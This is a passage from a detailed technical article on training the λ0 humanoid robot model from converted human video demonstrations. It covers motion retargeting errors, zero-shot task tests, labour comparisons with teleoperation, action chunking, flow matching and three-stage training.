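Chen and colleagues were stricter when they prepared data for individual tasks. They accepted a movement only if the palm was within 5 centimetres and 15° of its target, the pelvis dropped by no more than 10 centimetres and the body tilted by no more than 25°. If no version passed, they discarded the recording. The fallback for HumanVerse keeps more data but may let some badly aimed reaches into the training set. The October paper does not report how often the team used it.

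Replaying the chosen movement also supplies the missing information about the robot's state. At each moment, the simulator provides the joint positions and the direction of gravity, which the team pairs with the human video and the motion token. When Jiang and colleagues prepared data with a blank movement history instead of the simulated one, the trained robot never reached the basket in 20 trials.

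The simulation includes a floor but not the objects the robot handles, such as a cup. Jiang and colleagues added a downward force equal to the weight of an empty 200-gram basket, which is a reasonable approximation for a light object. For a heavy box, a replay without the load would give different joint positions and a different lean from those of a robot carrying it.

The correction also leaves most of the walking as it was. A person may cover more ground per step than the shorter G1, so the table can approach faster in the video than it would as the robot walked. Jiang and colleagues accept this mismatch because a robot with a camera can keep stepping until the table looks close enough. The researchers also found that a short step or slight lift of the leg could almost disappear when SONIC reproduced it, so they showed their demonstrators a live simulation and had them exaggerate the movement.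 The October paper does not mention a live simulation for the HumanVerse collectors, so the robot version may be missing some of the small shuffles that make natural recordings valuable.

### What an error of 4 centimetres means

The team checked inverse kinematics and token adjustment on 50 tasks, using about one hour of data. Chen and colleagues report the same check in more detail and used 112 recordings. The errors are averages from simulation.

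| Movement tested | Position error | Orientation error |
|---|---|---|
| SONIC reproduces the person directly | 17.03 cm | 36.06° |
| After inverse kinematics | 5.22 cm | 21.81° |
| After token adjustment | 3.83 cm | 10.85° |

Inverse kinematics accounts for almost nine tenths of the improvement in position, but token adjustment matters much more for the angle of the palm. The two work better together than separately. Eight rounds of inverse kinematics alone left a position error of 5.01 centimetres, barely better than one round, and eight rounds of token adjustment alone left 14.16 centimetres. Token adjustment needs a good starting point because each round can change the tokens only slightly.

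The initial error of 17 centimetres and the 2.6 centimetres that NVIDIA measured on the real robot are based on different targets. NVIDIA compared the robot with clips already converted to the G1's body. The λ0 team compares the robot's palm with a target based on the full-size person, so its figure includes the difference between the two bodies. SONIC can therefore miss a cup even when it accurately follows a reach converted to the G1's size.

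After correction, the hand's position is still off by an average of 3.83 centimetres, about half the width of an ordinary cup. A hand that far to one side may hit the cup with its fingers or thumb and knock it over. A palm tilt of 10.85° shifts a fingertip by almost another 2 centimetres if the fingertip is 10 centimetres from the centre of the palm. Pushing the back of a chair or holding a large box between two hands leaves more room for error.

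Jiang and colleagues provide the best evidence of how much a few centimetres matter. They first trained a policy on movements they had only rescaled, which had an average palm error of 6.5 centimetres. The robot reached the basket in 10 of 20 trials but never picked it up. They then refined the movements by replaying them in simulation, measuring the error and shifting the hand's target slightly in the opposite direction. This reduced the error to 1.65 centimetres, and the robot picked up the basket in 18 of 20 trials.

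Those two error figures allow for SONIC's slight delay in following a movement. Without that allowance they are 7.1 and 3.6 centimetres. Chen and colleagues do not mention one, so their 3.83 centimetres is probably better compared with the unadjusted 3.6 in the successful basket data. An average error of nearly 4 centimetres can therefore be small enough for a basket handle. Jiang and colleagues still think the method needs to improve before it suits precise work with the hands.

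The average error covers whole movements and both palms, so the error at the moment of grasping could be larger or smaller. It does not include the fingers, whose movements the team converts separately into the Revo2's six commands per hand. It also excludes mistakes in the original hand tracking, and it comes from only one hour of the 500-hour dataset.

The direction of the errors also matters. λ0 learns from many examples, so errors that scatter evenly around the target may partly cancel out, but if most reaches are too low, the policy will learn to reach too low. The robot demonstrations in the last stage of training can correct this, but only for the movements they contain. The published averages do not separate scattered errors from consistent ones.

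### Making the picture match

Even if the movement is converted perfectly, the training video shows human arms where λ0 will later see robot arms. The team reduces this difference through image alignment, which the October paper calls observation alignment. The first part is using matched cameras on the person and the robot.

Shi and colleagues had tried to correct the view afterwards. They estimated the distance to every point in the picture, calculated how the scene would look from the robot's height, and used an image generator to fill in areas the original camera had not seen. Recording from the robot's height from the start leaves much less of the picture to fill in.

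The λ0 team then replaces the person's arms in the pictures with the G1's. A program called SAM2 marks the person's forearms and wrist trackers, and another, DiffuEraser, paints over them with a plausible background. The team draws in the G1's arms, using the joint positions from the corrected movement, and fits them where the person's arms were. During training, it also crops and rotates the pictures slightly and varies their colours, to make λ0 less sensitive to small differences in view. On the robot, λ0 receives the camera's pictures unedited. Chen and colleagues found that both the drawn arms and the varied pictures improved their robot's scores overall, although the varied pictures alone worked best for closing a laptop.

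Because the robot's arm is fitted to the person's arm, the picture shows it reaching the cup even if the corrected movement would leave the palm 4 centimetres away. λ0 can therefore learn to associate a well-placed hand in the picture with a slightly misplaced one in the robot's state and commands.

Several differences remain. The October paper mentions replacing forearms and trackers, which suggests that the hands stay human. In the study by Chen and colleagues, people and robot wore matching blue gloves to make their hands look alike, but the October paper does not mention gloves for HumanVerse. The cameras may start at the same height, but they move differently because a person and a G1 do not sway, turn or crouch in the same way. Small crops and rotations can imitate a slight tilt of the camera, but they cannot show anything the person's camera never saw, such as the far side of a cup.

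### The simpler method in the September paper

Xu and colleagues describe a much shorter conversion in the September paper. SONIC's encoder turns the recorded body movement into tokens, and its controller follows the movement in simulation to produce the robot's joint positions. They convert the finger movements separately for the Revo2 hands. They describe neither the three-step correction nor the replacement of human arms in the video.

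This is essentially the starting point in the 50-task check, where the palm was 17 centimetres from its target on average. The choice of method could make a large difference to what λ0 learned from HumanVerse. But the two papers give the same robot scores, so it is unclear which conversion was used to train the model that achieved them. If it was the simpler one, λ0 reached those scores after learning from many badly aimed reaches, and no one has yet measured how the correction affects λ0.

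## What human demonstrations achieve alone, and what they cost

The team has tested converted recordings on a policy other than λ0. In seven tests, a real G1 attempted tasks it could have learned only from recordings of people. The companion studies also measured how long people took to make the demonstrations, so readers can check how much labour the human recordings save.

### What "zero-shot" means here

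*λ0*, the October paper, calls these tests zero-shot. The term usually describes a model that handles something without having seen any examples of it. Here it means that the policy's task training included many human demonstrations of the target task but no robot demonstrations. For the laptop test, people wearing the camera and trackers closed a laptop 200 times, and the team converted those recordings into robot commands.

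A task that nobody has demonstrated would be much harder. If the robot that learned to close a laptop were asked to close a suitcase, the policy would have to recognize that the two lids move in a similar way, find the suitcase lid's edge and choose a suitable movement. None of the seven tests required this. Chen and colleagues, who ran four of them, trained a separate policy for each task. They changed the objects and the robot's starting pose between trials, which they note tests how well a policy performs its own task, not whether it can take on a new one.

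The tests therefore show only whether a policy can learn a task from a person's converted movements without anyone steering a robot through it. That was far from certain, because the movements still contain errors after conversion.

### Which policy the robot used

In all seven tests, the robot ran π0.5, a vision–language–action model from the American company Physical Intelligence, rather than λ0. The researchers trained π0.5 on new human demonstrations recorded for each task, not on HumanVerse, and had it produce the same motion tokens and hand commands as λ0. The results are evidence about the converted recordings, but λ0 might do better or worse with them.

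The two companion studies also started from different versions of π0.5. Chen and colleagues used a version that Physical Intelligence had trained on data from other robots. They added no robot demonstrations of their four tasks, but the earlier training may well have included another robot opening a door or shutting a drawer. Jiang and colleagues, who ran the three long-range tests, loaded only the part of the model that reads images and text. Their study is the stricter test of what human demonstrations can do alone, because the part that generates actions started from scratch and learned entirely from converted human movement.

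### A laptop, a fridge, a curtain and a drawer

The four tests by Chen and colleagues involve little walking but a lot of coordination between the limbs and the trunk. The robot has to press a laptop shut with its right hand, hook its left hand into the gap of a fridge door and pull it open, draw a curtain back by one metre, and push a low drawer shut with its toe. The team trained each policy on 200 human demonstrations and then tested it in 20 attempts on the real robot.

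The researchers divided each task into three stages and stopped scoring at the first failure. In the fridge task, the hand must approach the gap, hook into it and open the door. A robot that hooks its hand into the gap but cannot move the door earns two thirds of the points for that trial. The table gives the average scores for three versions of the training movements.

| Task | SONIC reproduces the person directly | After inverse kinematics | After token adjustment |
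|---|---|---|---|
| Close the laptop | 0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Open the fridge | 0% | 31.7% | 38.3% |
| Pull the curtain | 28.3% | 51.7% | 53.3% |
| Close the drawer | 56.7% | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 21.3% | 47.1% | 51.7% |

Without correction, the robot never got its hand into position above the laptop or near the gap in the fridge door. This is consistent with the simulation, where its palms were more than 13 centimetres from their targets on both tasks. The drawer task needed much less correction, because the original foot movement was only about 7 centimetres off and the front of a drawer is a large target.

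Inverse kinematics produced most of the improvement. Token adjustment, the last step, raised the score on every task, but the total gain was 11 stages out of 240, and the researchers give no error bars. A second set of 20 trials could easily shift a score by that much, so the evidence for token adjustment is much weaker than the evidence for correcting the movement at all.

All three versions used the same edited and varied pictures. When the movements were fully corrected, these pictures raised the average score on the three tasks done with the hands from 27.8% to 48.3%.

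More demonstrations also raised the average over the four tasks, from 38.3% with 25 demonstrations per task to 51.7% with 200. That is about 4.5 points for each doubling, so recording a few more people is unlikely to fix the fridge policy.

### Carrying a basket and finding a bin

Jiang and colleagues tested longer movements in three tasks. In the first, the robot picks up a basket, carries it about 10 metres and puts it on a table. In the second, it walks about 5 metres to a pedal bin and stops where its foot can reach the pedal. In the third, it starts standing at the bin and presses the pedal. One policy learned the basket task, and another learned both bin tasks.

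Three people recorded 200 demonstrations of each task, plus 100 of walking with the basket. The researchers kept about 90% of the recordings after checking them. They tested the robot with targets at five places from the training data and at five new places, half a metre from the old ones. Each row of the table covers 20 trials.

| Task | Target location | Average stage score | Complete success |
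|---|---|---|---|
| Move the basket | Known | 71.3% | 40% |
| Move the basket | New | 75.0% | 40% |
| Walk to the bin | Known | 77.5% | 70% |
| Walk to the bin | New | 75.0% | 65% |
| Press the pedal | Known | 80.0% | 60% |
| Press the pedal | New | 78.3% | 60% |

The robot did about as well at the new places as at the known ones. It had evidently learned to find the target from the camera image, since a memorized path would have left it half a metre away. But half a metre is a small change, and the tests do not show how the robot would perform in a different room.

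The main difficulty was now carrying the basket to the table. The robot lifted the basket in 90% of trials at both known and new locations, but then often made a turning error and left the test area or missed the table. The 100 extra recordings of walking with the basket seem to have helped with this. Without them, complete success fell from 40% to 20% at known locations and from 40% to 30% at new ones, though these drops amount to only four trials and two trials.

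For these tasks, the researchers tested uncorrected movement only with the basket, and only with a target straight ahead. In all 20 trials, the robot failed to approach the basket properly. After the full correction, it completed the whole task in 65% of trials in the same setting. The researchers made no such comparison for walking to the bin or pressing the pedal, so the long-range tests as a group don't show how much the correction contributes.

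Removing the view of the second, forward-facing camera in both training and testing also cut success at reaching the bin, from 70% to 45% at known places and from 65% to 35% at new ones. λ0 has only one camera, so these navigation results are not a good guide to how well it would find a distant bin.

Jiang and colleagues tested the two halves of the bin task separately, and each half is easier than the full task. If failures in the two halves were independent, a robot that reached the bin in about two thirds of attempts and worked the pedal in 60% would manage both about 40% of the time. They demonstrated the full sequence but did not measure how often it works.

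### Why 62.2% is not a success rate

The October paper averages these results, weighting known and new locations equally. Mean progress is 51.7% on the four whole-body tasks, 76.2% on the three long-range tasks, and 62.2% across all seven.

The average scores depend on how the researchers divided each task into stages as well as on the robot's ability, so the first two figures do not show that long-range tasks are easier. Walking to the bin has only two stages, so a robot that reaches the right area but stops at a bad angle earns half the points. In the fridge task, getting the hand near the gap earns only a third. These scores are also not comparable with λ0's progress scores on the bottle task and its other real-world tasks, where the team awards points for each completed step even if the robot failed an earlier one.

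The 62.2% is easily confused with λ0's headline success rate of 62.5%, which comes from 25 successes in 40 trials on four other tasks, after training on robot demonstrations. Le Fil Robotique wrongly attributes the 62.5% to the seven tests. The 22.5-point lead it reports over the best competing model also comes from the four other tasks. TechNode correctly reports 62.5% for "real-world" tasks but doesn't say how many there were or what training came first.

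The published scores rule out a 62.5% success rate on the seven tasks. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the robot completed a whole task, but their stage scores set an upper limit. A score of 53.3% on the laptop means that the robot completed 32 of 60 stages. Since a full success takes three stages, it succeeded at most ten times in 20 trials. The limits for the fridge, curtain and drawer are seven, ten and twelve successes. Even if the robot reached all these limits, its average success rate over the seven tasks would be about 52%, using the measured rates for the long-range tasks. The true figure is probably lower, because many of the points may come from trials that ended partway through.

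Even 52% would be a good result for robots that no one had ever steered through the task, though about half of all attempts would still fail.

### Human and robot recordings for the same labour

Two of the tasks, closing the laptop and pulling the curtain, allow a direct comparison with teleoperation. Chen and colleagues trained separate π0.5 policies on human and robot demonstrations, with the same training settings and scoring. They also recorded the labour in person-seconds, adding up everyone's time spent on setup, calibration, fixing problems, recording and resetting the scene. One person can record a human demonstration, but the robot demonstrations took two people, one to steer the robot and one to reset it and the scene.

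On average, a human demonstration took 33.30 person-seconds and a robot demonstration 140.85. The human recordings therefore took 76.4% less labour each. But the researchers also used four times as many of them, so the totals were close:

200 × 33.30 = 6,660 person-seconds, or 1.85 person-hours

50 × 140.85 = 7,042.5 person-seconds, or 1.96 person-hours

The policies trained on human data scored 53.3% on average, and those trained on robot data scored 60.0% for nearly the same labour. A human demonstration took about a quarter as much labour as a robot demonstration, but four of them were slightly less useful for training than one robot demonstration.

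A robot demonstration took 2.92 times as much labour as a human one for the laptop and 5.45 times as much for the curtain, so the two tasks differ more than these averages suggest. These ratios and the average times together give the approximate labour for each task.

| | Close the laptop | Pull the curtain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-seconds per human demonstration | 32 | 34 | 33.30 |
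| Person-seconds per robot demonstration | 94 | 188 | 140.85 |
| Person-hours for 200 human demonstrations | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.85 |
| Person-hours for 50 robot demonstrations | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.96 |
| Score with human data | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Score with robot data | 63.3% | 56.7% | 60.0% |

For the laptop, teleoperation took about half an hour less labour and scored 10 points higher. For the curtain, the human recordings saved roughly 40 minutes and scored only 3 points lower, which many laboratories would accept. Human recording may be most worthwhile for tasks that are slow to teleoperate, although two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

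Chen and colleagues conclude that human data gives comparable scores and takes less labour to collect. The curtain result supports this fairly well. For the laptop, they point to a policy trained on 100 human demonstrations, which took 31% less labour than the 50 robot demonstrations. But that policy scored 48.3%, 15 points below the robot-trained one. A comparison with about 34 robot demonstrations, which would have taken the same labour as the 100 human ones, would be more useful, but the researchers did not train a policy on that number.

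The difference in average scores could be due to chance. The policies trained on robot data completed 72 of 120 stages, and those trained on human data completed 64, but each score comes from a single trained policy and 20 trials. The results don't support the idea that human data is several times more efficient, though they also don't show that robot data is always better for the same amount of labour.

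### Costs outside the labour count

This comparison leaves out some costs, most obviously that of the robot. The human demonstrations didn't need one, so ten people with ten sets of wearable equipment could record in ten kitchens at the same time. A laboratory with one G1 and many volunteers may reasonably choose human recordings even if they save no labour overall.

The result also depends on the number of operators assumed. If one person could both steer the robot and reset the scene in the same time, a robot demonstration would take about 70 person-seconds. Each human recording would then save only about half the labour, and 200 of them would take nearly twice as much labour as 50 robot demonstrations.

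Human recordings also have to go through the correction, which takes about 1.5 seconds per frame. A 15-second recording with 750 frames takes almost 19 minutes, and a workstation handling three at once would need about 21 hours for 200 of them. The correction runs unattended, so it is reasonable to leave it out of the labour figures, but a laboratory has to wait for it before training the policy and finding out whether the demonstrations were any good.

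Some recordings also fail the checks afterwards. Discarding one in ten, as Jiang and colleagues did, raises the cost of each usable recording by about 11%.

### The three speed-up figures

Alibaba's researchers give three different figures for how much faster human recording is. They are not three estimates of the same quantity.

| Speed-up | Robot | Human | What the times measure |
|---|---|---|---|
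| 4.23-fold | 140.85 person-seconds | 33.30 person-seconds | Total labour, laptop and curtain |
| 5.2-fold | 130 seconds | 25 seconds | Time on site, basket task |
| 3.4-fold | About 100 seconds | About 29 seconds | Estimate combining both studies |

The 4.23-fold figure is the ratio of human to robot demonstrations produced per person-hour. An hour of one person's work produces about 108 human demonstrations or 26 robot ones. Part of this advantage comes from human demonstrations needing one person instead of two.

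The 5.2-fold figure compares the time needed to record a demonstration and reset the scene. Jiang and colleagues timed ten demonstrations of the basket task with each method. Teleoperation took 70 seconds for the task and 60 for the reset, whereas a person needed 15 and 10. People walk faster than a steered robot, so a task that includes a 10-metre walk especially favours human recording. The figure leaves out the initial setup, which took 30 minutes for the robot and 5 for the person. Spread over 200 demonstrations, setup adds only 9 seconds to each robot recording and 1.5 to each human one.

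Jiang and colleagues did not train a policy on robot demonstrations of the basket task, so their timings show how quickly people can produce recordings, but not how many human recordings it takes to match one from a robot. On the laptop and curtain tasks, the need for more human recordings cancelled out most of the time saved.

The team advertises the 3.4-fold figure in the summary illustration at the start of the October paper. To calculate it, the researchers first halved the 140.85 person-seconds, because two people had been working, and rounded the result to 70 seconds. They rounded the human figure to 33. Then they averaged these with the times for the basket task:

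robot: (70 + 130) / 2 = 100 seconds

human: (33 + 25) / 2 = 29 seconds

100 / 29 ≈ 3.4

The halving assumes that both operators were busy the whole time. If one waited while the other worked, the elapsed time could have been longer than 70 seconds. The team says it did not measure this number and calls the 3.4-fold figure an estimate for representative tasks. The 29 and 100 seconds are averages over three tasks and two ways of counting. Le Fil Robotique presents them as the times for one representative task, but no task took those times.

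The estimate also doesn't apply to HumanVerse as a whole. An average HumanVerse episode lasts about 55 seconds, nearly twice the advertised 29, and that excludes the time spent putting on the trackers, travelling to a shop or tidying up a kitchen. The team has not published how much labour went into the 500 hours.

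## How the model chooses actions and how it is trained

λ0 is similar in design to π0.5, the model that the G1 ran in the seven zero-shot tests. Both have a backbone that takes in pictures and text, which in λ0 is Qwen3.5-2B, and a second network, the action expert, that generates the movement. The λ0 team also borrowed π0.5's way of writing down the robot's state and its method of producing actions. The two models differ more in what they put out and in what they learned from.

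### What goes in

Suppose the G1 is standing at the table with one arm half raised towards the bottle. λ0 receives one picture from the head camera, an instruction such as "throw the bottle away", and 44 numbers that describe the robot's joints, hands and lean.

The 44 numbers reach the backbone as text. The team rescales each one to lie between −1 and 1, divides that range into 256 equal bins and writes down the number of the bin. If the elbow's rescaled angle is 0.30, the calculation is

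(0.30 + 1) / 2 × 256 = 166.4

and the elbow goes down as 166, counting from zero. If the full range stands for 120° of movement, each bin is just under half a degree wide. The backbone therefore receives a short sentence followed by a row of whole numbers. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, handled the robot's state in the same way.

These inputs describe only the present moment. If the robot is at the bin with empty hands and the lid closed, it may have just dropped the bottle in or lost it on the way. The picture and joint positions could be the same in both cases, and λ0 has no earlier pictures to show which happened.

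λ0 receives an instruction for the whole task and produces movements directly from it, so the choice between grasping, walking and pressing the pedal depends on the current image and the position of the body. π0.5 first generates a shorter instruction for the next step, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces actions to match it.

### What comes out

The backbone converts its input into features, which are lists of numbers that represent the scene and the instruction. Each layer of the action expert receives some of these features and uses them to produce an action chunk, a sequence of 50 steps. Each step has 76 numbers. The first 64 are a motion token for SONIC, and the other twelve are hand commands. The whole chunk contains

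50 × 76 = 3,800 numbers

A language model normally produces its output one piece at a time, each piece depending on the ones before. Black, Brown and colleagues found that this took too much computation for controlling a robot in real time, which is one reason for having a separate action expert. The expert works on all 3,800 numbers together and refines them in ten rounds. The unfinished actions do not pass back through the backbone, so the larger network runs only once per chunk.

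### Why the actions come in chunks

λ0 seems almost certain to run at 50 steps per second, though neither λ0 paper states its control rate. *λ0*, the October paper, gives that rate for the four competing models, which the team adapted to the same G1 commands, and SONIC also works with 50 tokens per second. At that rate, each step lasts 20 milliseconds and one chunk covers one second of movement.

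A large model cannot make a new decision every 20 milliseconds, as a robot that takes 50 steps per second would need if each decision supplied only one step. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports an average delay of 108 milliseconds for π0.6, a later model from Physical Intelligence, with five rounds of refinement on a remote H100 graphics processor. The robot would take about five steps in that time, but have a new action for only one of them.

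Chunks fill this gap, but a long chunk commits the robot to movements based on an old picture. A humanoid walking at half a metre per second covers 50 centimetres during a full chunk, far enough to hit a bin that somebody has moved. Developers therefore usually have the robot carry out only the first part of a chunk before switching to a new one. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) gives the overlap between consecutive chunks as H − s steps, where H is the number of steps in a chunk and s is the number the robot carries out. If the robot carried out 20 steps out of 50, the overlap would be 30. The λ0 team has not published the number it uses.

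The robot also needs something to do while the model calculates. It could stop and wait, but when Black, Ren and colleagues' robot did this, it paused visibly between chunks. It could instead continue with the old chunk, but the new one may not follow on from it. Suppose the old chunk takes the robot past the left side of a chair and the new one past the right. Either route is fine, but switching mid-stride could make the robot stumble.

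Real-time chunking avoids such jumps by giving the model the steps the robot is already committed to, called an action prefix. The action expert keeps the prefix unchanged and generates a continuation, so if the robot has started to go left, the rest of the new chunk should also go left.

λ0 learned to do this during training, by essentially the method that Black, Ren and colleagues describe. Half of its training examples had no prefix, and the others had a prefix of up to eight steps, or 160 milliseconds at 50 steps per second. If a calculation took longer than that on the robot, λ0 would need a longer prefix than it had ever practised with. Black, Ren and colleagues allowed for up to ten steps. The λ0 team has not reported how long its model takes to produce a chunk or what computer it ran on, so it is unclear how much margin eight steps leave.

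The evidence for the method comes from robot arms. On two tasks, making espresso and building a cardboard box, Black, Ren and colleagues compared it with an older version of real-time chunking that fits the new chunk to the old one while the robot is running. The two versions performed about equally well, and both were faster than stopping to wait. The older version took 135 milliseconds per chunk, and the newer one took 108. In simulation, the newer version did better when the delay was two steps or more, and very slightly worse when the delay was shorter.

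### From noise to movement

The action expert produces a chunk by starting with random numbers and gradually turning them into actions. It learns how to do this by flow matching. During training, the team takes a recorded action, a, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

x_s = (1 − s)ε + s·a

The noise comes from a bell curve centred on zero. The value of s, chosen at random between 0 and 1, sets the proportions. At s = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at s = 1 it is the recorded action. The expert receives the mixture, the value of s and the features from the backbone. Its task is to predict

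v = a − ε

This difference is called the velocity. It is the rate at which the mixture changes as s increases, and is unrelated to the robot's speed.

One number from a chunk is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the recorded action is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and s is 0.25. The mixture and the correct velocity are

x = 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1

v = 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2

If the expert predicts 1.0 instead of 1.2, training adjusts its parameters so that it comes closer the next time.

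On the robot there is no recorded action to mix in, so the process starts from noise alone. The expert predicts a velocity, the program moves the number one tenth of the way, and the expert makes a new prediction from the new position. With a starting value of −0.4 and a correct prediction of 1.2 each time, every step adds 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12. The number goes from −0.40 to −0.28, then to −0.16, and after ten steps it reaches

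−0.4 + 10 × 0.12 = 0.8

The same thing happens to all 3,800 numbers at once, or to those outside the prefix if there is one.

Training the expert to predict 0.8 directly would work poorly because people do the same thing in different ways. Suppose half of the demonstrators pass a chair on the left, recorded as −1, and half on the right, recorded as +1. A model that predicts one number and minimizes its average squared error will learn to predict 0, which leads straight into the chair.

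Flow matching can keep the two routes apart. For a mixture x, the best prediction of the velocity is

v = (ā − x) / (1 − s)

where ā is the average of the recorded actions that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each one is. In the example with the chair, this average works out as

ā = tanh(s·x / (1 − s)²)

tanh is 0 at 0 and approaches +1 for large positive inputs and −1 for large negative ones. Early on, when s is small, the average is near 0 because the mixture contains little information about the route. As s grows, the average moves towards the closer route. Ten steps from a starting value of 0.4 give these positions, shown for every second step.

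| s | Position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 |

The number moves towards the middle at first, then turns and ends at +1. A start at −0.4 follows the mirror image of this path and ends at −1. The random starting value therefore determines which side of the chair the robot goes round, so two chunks calculated a moment apart can take different sides unless a prefix keeps them consistent.

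### Leaving out missing data

The masks that mark gaps in HumanVerse carry over to the action chunks. Every number in a chunk has a mask value, m, which is 1 if the number is usable and 0 if it is not. The training score, or loss, is the average squared error over the usable numbers:

L = Σ m·(v_predicted − (a − ε))² / Σ m

The training loss is the mean squared error over the numbers that have a valid recording, and a mask removes the rest. If the rim of a saucepan hides someone's right hand, for example, the mask removes the six commands for that hand and keeps the other 70 numbers in the step. If a chunk had just three numbers, with errors of 0.1 and 0.3 on two of them and no valid recording for the third, the loss would be (0.01 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.05, whatever the expert predicted for the third. The mask also removes failed conversions, steps beyond the end of an episode and the action prefix,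 which the expert does not have to predict.

The team gives all usable numbers equal weight. Of the 76 numbers in a step, 64 belong to the motion token, so the body makes up 84% of the numbers in the score and the hands 16%, or less when a hand is missing. Yet a few wrong finger commands can be enough to drop a bottle. HumanVerse's unreliable hand tracks are an argument against giving the hands more weight, but λ0 then has to get much of its finger skill from the other stages of training.

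### Three stages of training

The team trained λ0 in three stages, moving from human hands to human bodies and then to the robot. The table follows the October paper.

| Stage | Data | What λ0 learns to predict | Parts trained | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Seven public hand datasets | Future positions of both hands, as text tokens | Backbone | 200,000 |
| II | HumanVerse, converted for the G1 | 50-step action chunks | Backbone, action expert, layers for human data | 100,000 |
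| III | Teleoperated G1 demonstrations | 50-step action chunks | Backbone, action expert, layers and settings for the robot | 50,000 |

An update is one adjustment of the model's parameters after it has worked through a batch of examples. Each batch in Stage I contained 1,024 examples, so the stage used about 205 million in total, many of them repeats or near-identical neighbours. Stage I had twice as many updates as Stage II, but the team doesn't give λ0's batch sizes for the other two stages, so Stage I didn't necessarily involve twice as much training.

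At the end of a stage, the team passes on a running average of the model's parameters rather than their latest values. After every update, the average keeps 99.9% of its old value and takes 0.1% from the new parameters. This smooths out roughly the last thousand updates, so a single unusual batch has little effect on where the next stage starts.

### Stage I: hands in public videos

The seven datasets in Stage I are EgoDex, EgoVerse, HO-Cap, HOI4D, HoloAssist, HOT3D and VITRA-1M. Each pairs egocentric video with hand positions, either the dataset's own measurements or software estimates. VITRA-1M draws on several older video collections, including Ego4D, so λ0 also learned from footage that originally had no hand tracking.

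The datasets differ greatly in size. EgoDex has 829 hours and HOT3D only 13.9. If the team had drawn examples in proportion to size, EgoDex would have appeared about 60 times as often as HOT3D, and λ0 would have learned very little from the smaller dataset. Equal shares would have had the opposite problem, with the same few hours of HOT3D coming up again and again. The team chose a compromise and made each dataset's share proportional to the square root of its number of usable frames:

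p(d) = √N_d / (√N_1 + … + √N_7)

Here N_d is the number of usable frames in dataset d. If frames are roughly proportional to hours, EgoDex appears about √60 (nearly eight) times as often as HOT3D.

For each hand, three numbers give the wrist's position, six give its rotation and 60 give the three coordinates of each of 20 other joints, making 138 numbers for both hands. The team sorts each number into one of 256 bins, as it does with the robot's state, and writes them as text. The backbone receives a picture, an instruction and the current position of the hands, and learns to predict the positions that follow. If the video shows a hand approaching a mug, a good prediction is that the fingers will open and then close around the handle.

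This lets the team train the backbone on movement with the same kind of task it was already trained on, predicting the next piece of text. Black, Brown and colleagues trained π0.5 in the same order. They represented actions as discrete tokens for the first 280,000 updates because training is faster that way, then added an untrained action expert for another 80,000. *EXE* (2026), another model for robots with different bodies, is also trained on discrete action codes first. Its developers then attach an action expert and stop using the codes, so the backbone retains what it learned about movement only in its parameters.

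Likewise, λ0 no longer produces hand tokens after Stage I. But it has more to learn after its first stage than π0.5, whose first phase already included robot actions. Stage I contains no walking or crouching and no motion tokens, so λ0 has to learn all of these from Stage II onwards.

### Stage II: whole bodies from HumanVerse

Stage II trains the model on the converted HumanVerse recordings. Each example pairs an edited picture, an instruction and a simulated body state with the next 50 steps of motion tokens and hand commands. This stage also adds the action expert, which learns by flow matching while the backbone continues to train.

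In this stage and the next, the team mixes each example's recorded movement with four different draws of noise, which gives the expert four versions to train on. This should take much less computation than running four complete examples, because the backbone's features don't depend on the noise.

The training score in Stages II and III is based only on actions. Black, Brown and colleagues, by contrast, continued to train π0.5 on text and on pictures from the web after adding the action expert, to preserve its general knowledge. In their tests, a version trained without web data was significantly worse at following instructions about unfamiliar kinds of object. The λ0 team doesn't mention web data in any of the three stages. The original Qwen model was trained on plenty of it, but some of that knowledge may fade over 350,000 updates devoted to movement. This could matter if an instruction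 names an object that appears in neither HumanVerse nor the robot demonstrations.

### Separate layers for people and the robot

Converted human recordings and real robot recordings have the same format, with 44 numbers for the state and 76 for each action, but the team gives each source its own input and output layers. The input layer turns noisy actions into the expert's internal features, and the output layer turns the expert's result into velocities. Xu and colleagues explain in the September paper that the separate layers allow for differences in scale. Converted human movements may, for example, tend to be larger or faster than those of a teleoperated G1. The small input and output layers can adjust for such differences, while the expert between them learns what both sources have in common.

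The expert also receives 32 soft prompts for each type of body. These work a little like an instruction at the start of a text, but they consist of numbers the model learns in training rather than words someone writes. The team took this idea from X-VLA, an earlier model for robots with different bodies.

On the real G1, λ0 uses the layers and soft prompts for the robot, not those for human data. Stage II does not train the robot's layers, so they learn only from robot demonstrations. Every version of λ0 that the team tested on the robot had been through Stage III. Neither paper reports what λ0 can do on a G1 immediately after training on HumanVerse.

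The same arrangement accommodates robots whose commands have a very different format from the G1's. The simulated robot in SIMPLE, a benchmark of loco-manipulation tasks, keeps its own format for states and actions. The team pads shorter lists with empty entries to fit them into the same batch, and the mask excludes the empty entries from the score.

### Stage III: the real robot

In Stage III, the team trains λ0 on teleoperated demonstrations from the G1. This is the first stage to use images from the robot's own camera and movements of its own body as it handles real objects.

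Neither the September nor the October paper gives the number of robot demonstrations in this stage or their length in hours. The October paper describes them only as limited and costly. This is the most important figure missing from the account of λ0's training, because the human data is meant to reduce the need for robot data. A given success rate would be much more impressive with 20 robot demonstrations per task than with 2,000. By comparison, Black, Brown and colleagues report that their training data for π0.5 included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks.

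The missing number of demonstrations cannot be inferred from the number of updates. A model can train on the same small set of demonstrations many times, so 50,000 updates could come from a few dozen demonstrations or from thousands.

### Two accounts of Stage I

The September and October papers agree on the datasets for Stage I and on the square-root rule, but not on what the team trained.

| | September paper | October paper |
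|---|---|---|
| Parts trained | Backbone, action expert and hand layers | Backbone only |
| Hand movement | 138 continuous numbers per step | Text tokens from 256 bins |
| Training method | Flow matching | Token prediction |
| Passed on to Stage II | Backbone and action expert | Backbone |

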